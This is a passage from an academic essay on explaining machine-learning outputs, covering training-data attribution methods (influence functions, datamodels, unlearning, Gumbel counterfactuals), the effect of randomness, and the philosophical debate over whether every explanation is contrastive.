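A few extreme values probably account for the −0.55, since the rank correlation for the same network is 0.01, so the figure does not show that the estimates are reliably backwards. Deleting one random image may also have almost no effect to predict, whereas Koh and Liang tested the images with the largest estimated effects. Still, the results for these networks give no reason to trust the estimates as forecasts of retraining from scratch.

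The last column compares the estimates with a different change to the model, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. Write θˢ for the trained parameters, f for the network's predictions and D for a measure of how far a prediction has moved. The new parameters θ are those that minimise:

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to what they were. The second favors a worse fit to the deleted example z, and the third keeps the parameters near their old values. Roughly, the three terms together adjust the existing network to fit z less well while changing as little else as possible.

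Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer this other question. They trace most of the mismatch with retraining to three differences between the questions: influence functions start from the trained parameters, penalise large moves, and leave out the effect of further training. For most networks, the errors in the formula itself were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues give a good reason for leaving out further training. Developers often stop before a network has fully converged, so retraining also changes it in ways unrelated to the deleted example, which makes it harder to tell what the example did.

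Asking how a small adjustment to the existing network would change its output may be just as useful for finding mislabelled examples, but it is less suitable for the loan applicant. "You would have been approved if this case had not been in our data" describes what the lender would have decided after training without the case, and an estimate for a small adjustment doesn't support that claim. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prototype Language Models* that the estimates can also mix the effect of an example with chance differences between training runs.

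Ley and colleagues respond by building language models that are easier to trace. Their models predict each word from a few learned "prototypes", and training keeps each prototype close to a cluster of similar passages in the data. They report that attribution is about 500 times faster than with methods applied to an ordinary model using the same amount of memory. For models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, average accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of comparable ordinary models. A passage near an active prototype is a sensible candidate for an explanation, but its closeness doesn't establish whether the model would have written something else without it.

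### When several examples do the same work

Even exact leave-one-out retraining can miss past cases that together determine a decision. Suppose the lender uses rule B, which approves the applicant with an income of 47 because the nearest past income is 52. If we delete the 52, the nearest is 40, and rule B refuses her. Now suppose the data contains a second approved applicant with an income of 52. Deleting either 52 leaves the other, so no single deletion changes the decision, but rule B refuses her if we delete both.

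Philosophers call this overdetermination. Large datasets often contain many near-copies of the same example, so it is unlikely to be rare.

One remedy is to look for the smallest set of examples whose removal would flip the decision. For the approval under rule B, this set contains the two applicants with 52. For the refusal under rule A, it contains only the applicant with 98. The idea resembles Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause. Under that definition, each 52 is part of a cause, but neither is a cause by itself.

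The smallest set may not be the only one of interest. Under rule A, deleting both the 30 and the 40 lowers the threshold to 45, which also gets the applicant her loan. Neither deletion is enough alone. Their effects also aren't additive, since deleting the 30 leaves the threshold unchanged and deleting the 40 lowers it by 2.5, but deleting both lowers it by 5. The applicant with an income of 20 has no flipping set, because deletions can't bring the threshold below 36 as long as each group keeps at least one member.

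Finding the smallest set by brute force is impractical for large datasets. With 10,000 examples, there are almost 50 million pairs, and each would need its own retraining. The usual shortcut is to score every example separately, add up the scores and remove the highest-scoring examples. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, object that adding up scores ignores how examples interact and can count near-duplicates too often. It can also undercount them, as in the rule B example, where each single deletion has an exact effect of zero and so the sum is also zero.

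Tailor and colleagues instead score a whole set of training examples by how much more uncertain the prediction would be without it. A trained network gives one fixed output for each input, so they replace it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of uncertainty to each prediction. The method picks examples one at a time, taking account of those already picked, so it can detect that the second of two near-copies matters more once the first is gone. The score measures how much a prediction depends on certain examples, but it doesn't show which other output the model would give without them.

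To test the method, they removed the training examples it picked, retrained the model from scratch and checked whether a previously correct prediction became wrong. They did this for 100 test images from each of two datasets and for 50 test texts, removing larger and larger sets of examples. On the images, removing the examples picked by their scores flipped more predictions than removing those picked by influence functions, though an older method called TRAK was almost as good on one dataset. On the texts, influence functions tended to do best when the sets were small.

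Such a test gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest set whose removal flips a prediction. If removing 200 examples flips it, removing far fewer may also do so. Tailor and colleagues also removed only examples with the same label as the test case. In the loan example, this would restrict the search to the three refused applicants, so it could find the 30 and the 40 but not the 98.

In another experiment they knew in advance which training images were responsible for the errors. They stamped a small pattern on 1% of the training images and gave these images a wrong label, so the network learned to mislabel any image with the pattern. Each resulting error had 50 responsible training images. The uncertainty score ranked all 50 at the top, while influence functions found 6% of them and TRAK found 1%, which is no better than chance. Overdetermination may be part of the reason, since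 removing one stamped image hardly matters when 49 others have the same effect. However, a plain search for training images that the network represents similarly to the mislabeled image also found 98.5% of the responsible images, so the task was easy in that respect.

### Learning from many retrained models

*Datamodels* takes a different approach to the problem of interacting examples. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) fix one input and one training procedure, and predict the output from nothing but a list of which examples were in the training set. The simplest such predictor, or datamodel, is linear:

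predicted output = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is 1 if its example was in the training set and 0 otherwise. Researchers find the weights by training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting the formula to their outputs. Ilyas and colleagues report that even linear datamodels can predict the outputs of deep networks.

The two applicants with an income of 52 show why random subsets help. If the other past cases stay fixed, and 1 means approval and 0 refusal, Rule B gives 1 when the data contains at least one of the two and 0 when it contains neither. The linear formula that best fits these four combinations is 0.25 + 0.5s₁ + 0.5s₂. It gives 0.25 with neither applicant, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, so it is right every time if anything above 0.5 counts as an approval. Deleting either applicant from the full data changes nothing, but each gets a weight of 0.5 because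 some subsets contain only one of them. The weight is therefore an average over datasets the lender never had, and it can't be read as the effect of deleting an applicant from the actual one.

According to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025), methods based on retraining typically need tens of thousands of training runs. Researchers therefore often use a smaller collection of retrained models only to check methods that need less computation. For each retrained model, they add up a method's scores for the examples in the subset that model was trained on. They then compare the order of these sums with the order of the models' actual outputs. The rank correlation between the sums and the outputs is called the linear datamodeling score, and it is 1 when the two orders match perfectly.

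Zhao and colleagues use the linear datamodeling score to evaluate a method that compares small patches of a generated image with patches of the training images and needs no access to the model. The score is a reasonable test of whether a method ranks influential examples correctly, but a method that overestimated every effect tenfold would still get a perfect score. The size of the effect matters to the loan applicant, because a deletion that lowers the threshold from 50 to 48 would not get her the loan, while one that lowers it to 46 would.

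Other tests involve no retraining. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, mainly check whether the highest-ranked training images share the shape, colour or style in question. They trained an image generator on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then applied their method to red triangles, which the generator had never seen. The top-ranked image had the right shape or colour about 91% of the time. This is good evidence that the method can separate shape from colour, but an image can have the right colour without having affected the output.

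### Removing a whole group

People are often more interested in a kind of data, such as all the paintings in one style, than in single examples. The ideal is still to retrain the model, but without the whole group. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida et al., 2026) approximates this retraining with machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

Their method is for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For example, to remove the influence of cat photographs from a model trained on ten classes of photographs, the method adds noise to a cat photograph and trains the model to steer it towards similar photographs from the other nine classes. The training also keeps the model's behaviour on those nine classes mostly unchanged. The method then takes an image that the original model generated and estimates how much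 less likely the adjusted model is to generate it. The larger the drop, the more the cat photographs contributed to that image. This estimate doesn't show what the model would have generated without them.

For comparison, Murata and colleagues trained ten models from scratch, each without one class. Unlearning identified the same most influential class as retraining for 72.7% of 2,048 generated images. A simple measure of how closely an image resembles each class matched retraining for 66.2%, and the best method that adds up scores for single images matched it for 71.6%. Unlearning took about 2 hours in total, the summed scores took 35 hours, and retraining took 208.

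The saving in time is large, but the explanation gives the wrong class for more than a quarter of the images. Agreement on the full ranking of the ten classes is weak, with a rank correlation of 0.27. When Murata and colleagues tested 16 artistic styles, unlearning agreed with retraining on the most influential style in only 45.6% of cases, compared with 33.8% for resemblance.

The comparison for artistic styles also had a narrower aim. Training a large image generator from scratch 16 times would have cost too much, so every model started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator that others had already trained on a huge collection of images. Leaving out a style removed it only from the later fine-tuning, so any pictures in that style in the original collection still affected the model. An artist who wants to know whether her work contributed to an image would need an answer that covers both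 the original training and the fine-tuning.

### What a dataset lacks

Deleting training examples can't show the effect of examples that were never in the dataset. Buijsman gives the example of face recognition systems that worked well for people with light skin but much less well for people with darker skin. The diagnosis was that the training data consisted mainly of light-skinned faces, and a more representative dataset reduced the gap considerably. Buijsman treats the diagnosis as the answer to a contrastive question, in which the fact is a large gap in accuracy and the foil is a much smaller one. The explanation is that the data contained few dark-skinned faces rather than more of them.

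Suppose 950 of 1,000 training faces are light-skinned and 50 are dark-skinned. Training reduces the average error, and cutting the error rate on light-skinned faces by one percentage point lowers that average by 0.95 points, while the same cut on dark-skinned faces lowers it by 0.05. The first reduction is 19 times as large, so training tends to favor light-skinned faces where the model can't improve on both.

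The repair is the strongest evidence for the explanation, because it comes close to the ideal of retraining on different data. It would be conclusive if the developers had changed nothing else. But new versions of a product often differ in other ways, and Buijsman gives no figures for the gap before and after the repair, so his account doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the data.

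"Too few dark-skinned faces" can also mean two things. If the problem is dark-skinned faces' share of the data, deleting some of the light-skinned faces should make the system better at recognising dark-skinned ones. If the problem is the number of examples, only adding more dark-skinned faces will help. A developer could find out which it is by retraining the system on each altered dataset.

Buijsman remarks that few technical tools address how a model depends on its training data. This is more accurate for the make-up of a whole dataset than for single outputs, which the methods above do address. Koh and Liang warn that influence functions rely on the model not changing much, and they leave open how to estimate the effect of a subpopulation, such as all the patients from one hospital.

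An explanation of the gap may also not explain any particular mistake. Suppose the system fails to recognise a woman with dark skin. She can point out that it fails more often for people like her, and that the training data is a likely reason. But the system makes mistakes with light-skinned faces too, and it might have failed on her photograph even after training on a balanced dataset. To find out, someone would have to retrain it on such a dataset and try her photograph again.

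## When the outcome depends on chance

If someone retrains the face recognition system on a balanced dataset and it now recognises the woman, they can't be sure the new data made the difference, because training involves random choices and another run on the old data might have produced a system that recognised her too. Chatbots also involve chance after training. They usually pick each word at random, according to probabilities the model calculates, so the same prompt can produce different replies. If chance decided between the fact and the foil, it is unclear what could explain why we got one rather than the other.

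### An event with causes but no contrast

Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that nothing can explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another. He holds that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. A contrastive answer must cite something that the alternative's history would have lacked, as in his Melbourne example. Suppose a coin toss is a matter of chance and the coin lands heads. Everything that led up to heads would have led up to tails in the same way, so "why heads rather than tails?" has no positive answer. Lewis adds that the probabilities don't matter, so the same is true of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time.

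The plain question "why did it land heads?" does have an answer, because a chance event still has causes. Lewis discusses one form of answer, from Railton (1978), that derives the event's chance from the laws and the circumstances and then adds that the event happened. This works even if the chance was small. Lewis sees that as an advantage over Carl Hempel's older theory, under which improbable events have no explanation.

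Suppose a language model writes word B. An explanation in Railton's form is that the prompt and the model's parameters gave B a probability of 0.3, and the program drew B. This explanation has no foil. If Lewis is right, some events have only a non-contrastive explanation, so not every explanation has a foil.

Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, thinks some of the puzzle remains even for the plain question. If the event's chance was fixed at some earlier time, there is still a sense in which the event happened for no reason, even if we have explained it. This seems right about word B, since the explanation covers why B had a probability of 0.3 but nothing after that. Lewis can accept this, because he claims only that the plain question has an informative answer.

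### Factors that shift the odds

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls Lewis's kind of compromise untenable. If we can explain chance events, he argues, we can also explain why one occurred rather than another. On his analysis, we take it as given that either the fact or the foil occurred, and ask whether a factor changes the probability of the fact under that assumption. (Non-contrastivists can use this too, since it turns a contrastive question into a plain one with an extra assumption.)

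Suppose a language model continues "She took her dog to the" with "vet", and we want to know why it didn't write "park". These are made-up probabilities for three versions of the prompt:

| Prompt | "vet" | "park" | Other words | Probability of "vet", given "vet" or "park" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| With an instruction to name a place | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
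| With "sick" before "dog" | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The instruction makes "vet" and "park" more likely by the same amount, so it doesn't help explain why the model wrote "vet" rather than "park". Lipton's free evening has the same role in the theatre example. The word "sick" does help, because it raises the last figure from 0.40 to 0.90. Jacovi and colleagues measured the same quantity in their text classifiers, so Hitchcock's analysis gives contrastive attribution a philosophical basis, even for models that choose their words at random.

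Lewis's claim also looks too strong by his own standards. He counts one event as a cause of another if the second would have been much less probable without the first. So "sick" is a cause of "vet", but it would not have been a cause of "park", which it made less likely. The two histories therefore differ, and "sick" is the kind of difference that Lewis says answers a contrastive question. His claim fits the coin example better, because the toss is as much a cause of heads as it would have been of tails.

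A narrower version of his point still holds. If the program had drawn "park", the prompt would still have contained "sick", and the probabilities would still have been 0.72 and 0.08. So "sick" explains why "vet" was the likelier word, but not why this draw produced it. This is more obvious when the program draws the unlikely word. Nobody would accept "it wrote 'park' rather than 'vet' because the dog was sick", yet "sick" still passes Hitchcock's test, which requires only a change in probability. A defender could reasonably reply that a full account should include factors that made the outcome less likely, but that wouldn't identify anything that favoured "park".

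### Replaying the same luck

Software seldom relies on true chance. Most programs compute their "random" numbers from a starting number, the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can work out the next word in advance. In that case Lewis's argument doesn't apply, because "vet" and "park" would have come from different random numbers. "Because the random number was 0.31 rather than 0.97" is a correct contrastive explanation, but a useless one. Keeping the random numbers fixed and changing something else is more useful.

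Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this with a technique known as the Gumbel-max trick. The program gives each word its own random number, or noise, adds it to the logarithm of the word's probability, and picks the word with the largest total:

chosen word = the w with the largest ln p(w) + noise(w)

If the noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, each word comes up exactly as often as its probability requires. Suppose the noise is 0.2 for word A and 1.5 for word B:

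| Probabilities of A and B | Total for A | Total for B | Chosen word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 1.5 = 0.30 | B |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.11 + 0.2 = 0.09 | −2.30 + 1.5 = −0.80 | A |

The program wrote B in the original case, but with the same noise it would have written A if a different prompt or model had raised A's probability above about 0.79. We can therefore explain B much as we explained the loan refusal. The program wrote B rather than A because A's probability was 0.7 rather than more than about 0.79.

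Usually only the text survives and the noise is lost. Ravfogel and colleagues recover noise that could have produced the text. At each position, their method

1. draws a total for the word that did appear,
2. draws totals for all the other words, on condition that they are smaller, and
3. subtracts each word's log-probability from its total, which leaves the noise.

Many noise values could have produced the same text, so the result is a range of possible answers. If we know only that B appeared when A had a probability of 0.7 and B had 0.3, two thirds of the possible cases lead to A once the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1. A fresh run with the new probabilities would give A nine times out of ten. The figures differ because the first is about what would have happened on one past occasion, while the second is about how the changed system behaves in general. Ravfogel and colleagues use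 Judea Pearl's distinction between the two, in which the first is a counterfactual and the second an intervention.

The researchers used the method to look for side effects of changing a model. One change edited GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2, to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Others steered a model towards honesty or trained it to follow instructions. For each change, the original model continued 500 openings from Wikipedia sentences, and the changed model then continued the same openings with the recovered noise. Few of these sentences were related to the change, so a precise change should have left them almost untouched. After instruction training, however, one continuation described a squash player instead of a weightlifter. The edits of single facts were the most precise, but even they altered the text by 10 to 15%.

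In 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, the edited model moved it to Rome only 55% of the time. It also changed other details. In one sentence, it changed the founder from "Bernard le Gendre" in 1308 to "Pope Hadrian" in 1108.

This is good evidence that the changes have side effects, but the percentages are harder to interpret. Once one word differs, every later word follows a different text, so the two versions diverge even with the same noise. A large difference could come from many separate effects or from one early difference in wording.

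*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the technique to student writing and uses the recovered noise to adjust how closely a new text resembles a given one. This is a sensible way to control resemblance, but the new text can't show what a student would have written, because people don't write by adding Gumbel noise to log-probabilities.

### The same probabilities with a different answer

The Gumbel-max trick is only one way to draw words with given probabilities. Another program could give each word a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, as long as the word's probability, and pick a random point on the line. With two words, both methods give the same odds for the counterfactual. With three they can disagree:

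| Word | Old probability | Old stretch | New probability | New stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 |

If the random point is 0.65, the program writes B under the old probabilities and would have written C under the new ones, even though B has become more likely. The Gumbel method would never make this switch. If it chose B, then B had the largest total. The change in probabilities raises B's total by 0.51 and C's by only 0.29, and it lowers A's, so B's total is still the largest whatever the noise was.

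Counting how often each word comes up can't show which answer is right, because the two programs produce the same words equally often. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the counterfactual depends on the choice of program. They favour the Gumbel method because it is simple and matches a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. They also prove that if a program adds independent noise to each word's score, the noise must be Gumbel noise to reproduce the model's probabilities.

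These are good reasons to adopt a convention, but they don't show how any particular chatbot draws its words. The company that runs the chatbot can check this in the code. If the code uses stretches of a line to draw words, the Gumbel answer describes what a different program would have written.

### One dataset, many models

Training a neural network usually involves chance in at least two places. The program gives the parameters random starting values, and it picks at random which examples to process together at each step. The same data can therefore yield different models.

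Suppose the lender trains a network on its past cases, and 40% of seeds produce a network that would approve the applicant. The lender's network happens to refuse her. The lender then deletes one past case and retrains once, and the new network approves her. Even if the deleted case had no effect, a new seed would have produced this apparent data contrast 40% of the time.

The remedy is to train many networks with the case and many without it. If the share that approve her rises from 40% to 70%, a hundred runs of each kind are enough to show it. If it rises only to 41%, the lender needs nearly 20,000 runs of each kind to be reasonably sure.

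Even with the same seed, the two runs may soon have little in common, because deleting one case can change how the program shuffles all the others. The lender could keep the old order and skip the deleted case, but as with the choice of sampler, it would then have to decide which random choices count as the same in both runs.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore change the question. Instead of asking what one model would have done without an example, they ask how the whole spread of outputs across training runs would change. They measure the influence of an example z as:

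influence of z = Δ(outputs of models trained with z, outputs of models trained without z)

Here Δ can be any measure of the difference between two distributions, such as the change in the average or in the variance (how widely the outputs scatter). It can also be the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one has to move the outputs to turn one distribution into the other.

The choice of measure can determine whether a past case appears influential. Suppose an applicant needs a score of 50 for a loan and gets 45 in every run. Without a certain past case, half the runs would give her 20 and the other half 70. The average would still be 45, so by that measure the case has no influence. But half the runs would now approve her, and the Wasserstein distance is 25 because every score has moved by 25. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small artificial task, where removing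 one example barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions much more scattered. They also point out that the linear datamodeling score, the usual test of attribution methods, uses only averages.

Their method still needs many training runs on the full data, but not new ones for every deletion. For each trained model, it estimates how the parameters would have shifted without the example, either by tracing the example's effect through the training run or by using influence functions. It then uses the shifted models in place of retrained ones. On a concrete-strength dataset, the estimated distribution was closer than the original one to the distribution of models actually retrained without some of the data. On handwritten digits, the method identified examples whose removal would reduce the scatter, and retraining confirmed this.

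Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer another explanation for the poor match between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining. They call such tests "not broken, just noisy". Deleting one example from a large dataset changes the distribution very little, so a method could predict that small change well but not the result of a single retraining. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions measure something somewhat different from the effect of leave-one-out retraining, and both explanations may be partly right. The experiments used small networks, though. For current language models, Ley and colleagues consider averaging over many training runs prohibitively expensive, so developers often have one trained model and no way to see how much of its behaviour came from the seed.

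### Contrasts that remain

Chance does not affect a question about the probabilities themselves. An applicant might ask, "Why did I have a 40% chance of approval rather than 70%?" If a particular past case made that difference, an ordinary data contrast answers her question. The fact and the foil are then two probabilities, or two whole distributions, rather than decisions about her.

If the applicant still asks about her actual refusal, the lender can cite the same past case under Hitchcock's analysis, because that case made refusal more likely. But the lender shouldn't tell her that she would have been approved without that case. That claim is about one training run, and to support it the lender would need a record of the seed and a rule for what counts as the same random outcomes in a run with different data. With both, the lender can retrain the model and give her a definite answer, though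 another reasonable rule might give a different one.

She could also ask why the lender got this seed rather than one that would have led to her approval. If an employee typed in 42 out of habit, the habit is the explanation. If the seed came from a device that measures a truly random physical process, the case is like Lewis's coin, and we may only be able to tell her how the device works and what number it produced.

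## The dispute over whether every explanation is contrastive

If Lewis is right about chance events, he has refuted contrastivism, the view that every explanation has a foil once we state it fully. But Hitchcock disputes Lewis's argument, and most of the debate is about ordinary events, such as bank robberies and trips to the theatre, where chance isn't the issue. Non-contrastivists hold that we can explain a fact without any foil, and that we should analyse contrastive explanations in terms of non-contrastive ones. The dispute is about how "why p?" relates to "why p rather than q?", where p is the usual symbol for the fact and q for the foil.

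### The case for a foil in every question

When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton is said to have answered that the money was there. The exchange became a standard example after the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used it in 1981, though the real Sutton denied having said this, according to the Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Sutton, Willie*. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2017) recounts Garfinkel's version, in which a priest asks the question because he wants to know why Sutton doesn't lead a good life instead. The words of the question alone didn't determine what would answer it. Garfinkel and van Fraassen concluded that such a question is ambiguous until someone supplies a foil, the alternative that the explanation should rule out.

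Garfinkel also thought that the wrong foil could do harm. He discusses a medical journal article that, on his account, recommended brain surgery for potential rioters. Its authors asked why some people rioted and others didn't, so they looked for differences between individuals. If we ask instead why there was a riot rather than no riot, the answer may be conditions that the rioters shared with their neighbours, which comparing individuals can't reveal.

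James Woodward's theory of explanation, published in 2003, gives contrastivists a more precise version of their view. What we explain, according to Woodward, is always that some variable Y has a particular value y. The explanation consists of a generalisation that relates Y to another variable X, and a statement that X has the value x. It has to meet three conditions:

1. The generalisation and the statement about X are at least approximately true.
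2. According to the generalisation, Y has the value y when X has the value x.
3. The generalisation correctly describes at least one change to X that would have given Y a different value.

A variable has more than one possible value, so on this theory every explanandum comes with alternatives, even if the asker hasn't thought of them.

In *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, Buijsman (2022) applies Woodward's theory to the outputs of algorithms. On this account, an explanation is a generalisation that matches the algorithm's output, within a chosen margin, for the actual input and for at least one input with a different output. A statement of rule A from the loan example would qualify, since it correctly gives a refusal at an income of 47 and an approval at 51.

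But Buijsman also argues that a contrast explains little by itself. In his example, someone throws a baseball and breaks a window. The window may have survived if the Earth had a certain larger mass, because the ball would have hit the ground first. Someone who doesn't know this reason learns almost nothing from the contrast. It is more helpful to hear that the window would have survived a slower ball, but Buijsman thinks this is because it suggests the rule that glass breaks when hit above a certain speed. If he is right, a contrast is never a complete explanation, even if every explanation includes one.

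Contrastivism can also solve an old puzzle about irrelevant information. Suppose someone says that a sample of salt dissolved in water because a wizard had cast a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under such a spell dissolves. This is a bad explanation, even though the generalisation is true. Gijsbers, who was still a contrastivist in 2011, argued that mentioning the spell suggests a contrast with ordinary salt, which dissolves too. In a second story, a sorcerer's apprentice mistakes a lump of enchanted salt for silicon dioxide and asks why it dissolves. "Because it is enchanted salt" is a good answer here, because the contrast is with silicon dioxide, which does not dissolve.

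This is a good solution, but it depends mainly on a contrast in the answer. A non-contrastivist can agree that an explanation must cite something that makes a difference and still deny that the question needs a foil.

According to Gijsbers, non-contrastivists can reply to the Sutton example in two ways. They can say that Sutton did explain why he robbed banks, and that the priest wanted to know something else as well. In that case, any answer to a contrastive question also answers the plain one. Or they can say that Sutton gave part of the explanation and the priest wanted another part. Answering the plain question then takes much more, since the answer has to combine the answers to all the contrastive ones.

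### What "p rather than q" might mean

Non-contrastivists also need to say what a contrastive question asks for, if not a special kind of explanation. Temple, Carroll, Ruben, Hitchcock and Strevens have all offered analyses. They are easiest to compare on Lipton's theatre case:

| Proposal | How to explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* |
|---|---|
| Temple (1988) and Carroll (1997) | Explain why he saw *Jumpers*, and explain why he did not see *Candide*. |
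| Ruben (1987) | Explain why he saw *Jumpers*, and explain why his seeing it prevented him from seeing *Candide*. |
| Hitchcock (1999) | Explain why he saw *Jumpers*, taking it as given that he saw one of the two. |
| Strevens (2008) | Give the causes of his seeing *Jumpers*, and describe the likeliest way for him to have seen *Candide* instead. Every actual event that conflicts with this description must be a cause of his seeing *Jumpers*. |

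Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he chose *Jumpers* over the other play, but not why he went out. This is a problem for any analysis on which answering the contrastive question includes fully answering "why did he see *Jumpers*?" Such an analysis implies that the contrastive question is at least as hard as the plain one, but in this case it is easier.

Carroll replies that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. But a preference only ranks alternatives, as Gijsbers points out, and someone can prefer one thing to another while hating both. A voter might loathe Hillary Clinton but loathe Donald Trump even more. Her preference explains why she voted for Clinton rather than Trump, but not why she voted for Clinton, because she could have chosen another candidate or stayed at home. This seems decisive against Carroll's reply, at least if answering a plain question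 requires more than one relevant fact.

Shan objects to Temple and Carroll on different grounds. When p and q exclude each other, "p and not-q" is logically equivalent to p. Only one person could become president in 2016, so explaining why Trump did and Clinton did not is just explaining why Trump did. Shan thinks Trump's majority of the electoral votes explains why he became president, but not why he rather than Clinton did, because we want to know why he got that majority and she didn't. This example is less convincing than Lipton's, because someone who asks simply why Trump became president probably also wants to know how he got the majority. The plain question may therefore be no easier to answer here than the contrastive one.

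Ruben's analysis also has a problem with the case of Smith and Jones. Lipton objects that one man's paresis doesn't protect the other from it, so we can't explain the difference between them by saying that one case prevented the other. Ruben later allowed relations other than prevention between the two facts. The objection also doesn't count against Ruben if, as Gijsbers argues, the question about Smith and Jones is two questions. But this doesn't help Ruben with the theatre case, where seeing one play did prevent Lipton from seeing the other. The first half of Ruben's analysis still requires an explanation of why Lipton saw *Jumpers*, including why he went out.

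Strevens's analysis better identifies the relevant cause. The most likely way for Lipton to have seen *Candide* would presumably have involved him preferring older plays, which conflicts with his actual preference. But Strevens also requires a causal explanation of the visit to *Jumpers*, and Lipton's taste in plays is not enough to provide one.

Only Hitchcock's analysis gives the right result, because it doesn't require us to explain why Lipton went out. Gijsbers notes that this result doesn't depend on Hitchcock's view that explanations raise or lower probabilities. Someone who thinks that explaining an event means listing everything that made a difference to it can limit the list to what made the difference between *Jumpers* and *Candide*.

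It is less clear whether this is a victory for non-contrastivism. Shan suggests that a contrastivist could accept Hitchcock's analysis and say that a foil has always been an assumption that limits the alternatives. Gijsbers has used the same assumption on both sides of the dispute. In 2011, he thought that the need to assume "p or q" was decisive against Temple and Carroll, because it showed that contrastive explanations have something that plain ones lack. In 2017, he used it to defend non-contrastivism.

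Shan adds that even if we can reduce every contrastive explanation to a plain one, the plain ones are not necessarily more fundamental, because we might also be able to reduce every plain explanation to a contrastive one. Contrastivists propose doing this by reading "why p?" as "why p rather than not-p?".

### A green flame and no other colour

Paul Humphreys (1989) and Paul Markwick (1999) offer a counterexample to contrastivism. Someone sees a sample of copper burn green and asks why. She wants to know why it burned green, not why it burned green rather than red or any other particular colour.

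In this form the example is a weak objection. On Woodward's theory, the explanandum is that the variable "colour of the flame" has the value "green". Red is one of the variable's other values whether or not the asker thinks of it, so a question can have a foil that nobody has in mind.

Gijsbers therefore makes the example harder. Suppose she asks why there is a green flame here. A contrastivist asks whether she means a green flame rather than a flame of another colour, rather than some other green object, or rather than something that only looks like a green flame. She says she means none of these. The contrastivist can then only suggest that she wants to know why there is a green flame here rather than no green flame.

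Ruben calls this kind of rewording "a tedious pleonasm", because explaining why something happened rather than not is the same as explaining why it happened. Hitchcock's analysis supports him. A foil such as *Candide* shortens the answer by giving us something to assume. "Why a green flame rather than no green flame?" lets us assume only that there either was or was not a green flame, which we already knew. Gijsbers now agrees that the rewording looks like an ad hoc move to save contrastivism.

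He defended it better in 2011, arguing that it gives us one theory for all questions. On that theory, a contrastive question gets easier, or at least no harder, as the foil becomes more specific. If we can explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers* rather than reading a book, we can also explain why he went rather than reading *Gravity's Rainbow* for the twenty-second time. "Not-p" is the least specific foil, so "why p rather than not-p?" is the hardest question about p. This would explain why it is harder to say why Lipton saw *Jumpers* than why he saw it rather than *Candide*.

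Lipton thinks a foil can also make a question harder to answer, which is a difficulty for this theory. His mood for a philosophical play, he says, may explain why he saw *Jumpers*, but not why he saw it rather than *Candide*. Gijsbers answers that the mood explains neither. If another philosophical play was on that evening, the mood doesn't explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*, whether or not the question mentions the other play. That seems right if an answer to the plain question has to account for the choice of play, but someone who requires less of the answer could reasonably side with Lipton.

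So there is a reason to accept "not-p" as a foil, much as mathematicians accept a set with no members because it makes their theory simpler. But a contrastivist who defends it this way gives up the claims that people always have alternatives in mind and that a question without a stated foil is ambiguous. The remaining claim is closer to the one Shan reports from Petri Ylikoski, that we can analyse every explanandum as contrastive and that doing so is fruitful. The green flame example doesn't refute this claim, because the claim is about which analysis is most useful.

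Strevens argues against even this modest rewording. In Shan's reconstruction, explaining why p rather than not-p requires us to explain why not-p did not occur, but we can explain why p without doing so. The two questions would then differ, and the contrastivist would have replaced one with the other.

Shan illustrates the difference with rising sea temperatures. Scientists who are certain that some factor causes the rise can answer "why are sea temperatures rising?" To explain why temperatures are rising rather than not, they would also have to show why this factor outweighs another that lowers temperatures.

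Ruben says that "rather than not" adds nothing to a question, while Strevens says that it adds a further task. The sea example suggests that their disagreement depends on what we expect of an answer to the plain question, without "rather than not". If the answer only has to name one factor that contributes to the warming, then explaining why that factor outweighs any cooling is extra work, as Strevens says. But if the answer has to show why the sea is getting warmer overall, it must already deal with anything that cools the sea, and "rather than not" is redundant, as Ruben says.

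### A complete explanation that nobody can give

Gijsbers (2017) reconciles the two sides by setting the highest possible standard for a plain answer. He argues that if the woman really rejects every narrower foil, she must be asking for everything that made a difference to there being a green flame here. That would include why the flame is green, why anything is burning, and why it is burning in this place. On this view, a contrastive explanation is a fragment of the complete, non-contrastive one. We can use foils to divide the whole into fragments or put the fragments together to form the whole, and both methods describe the same structure.

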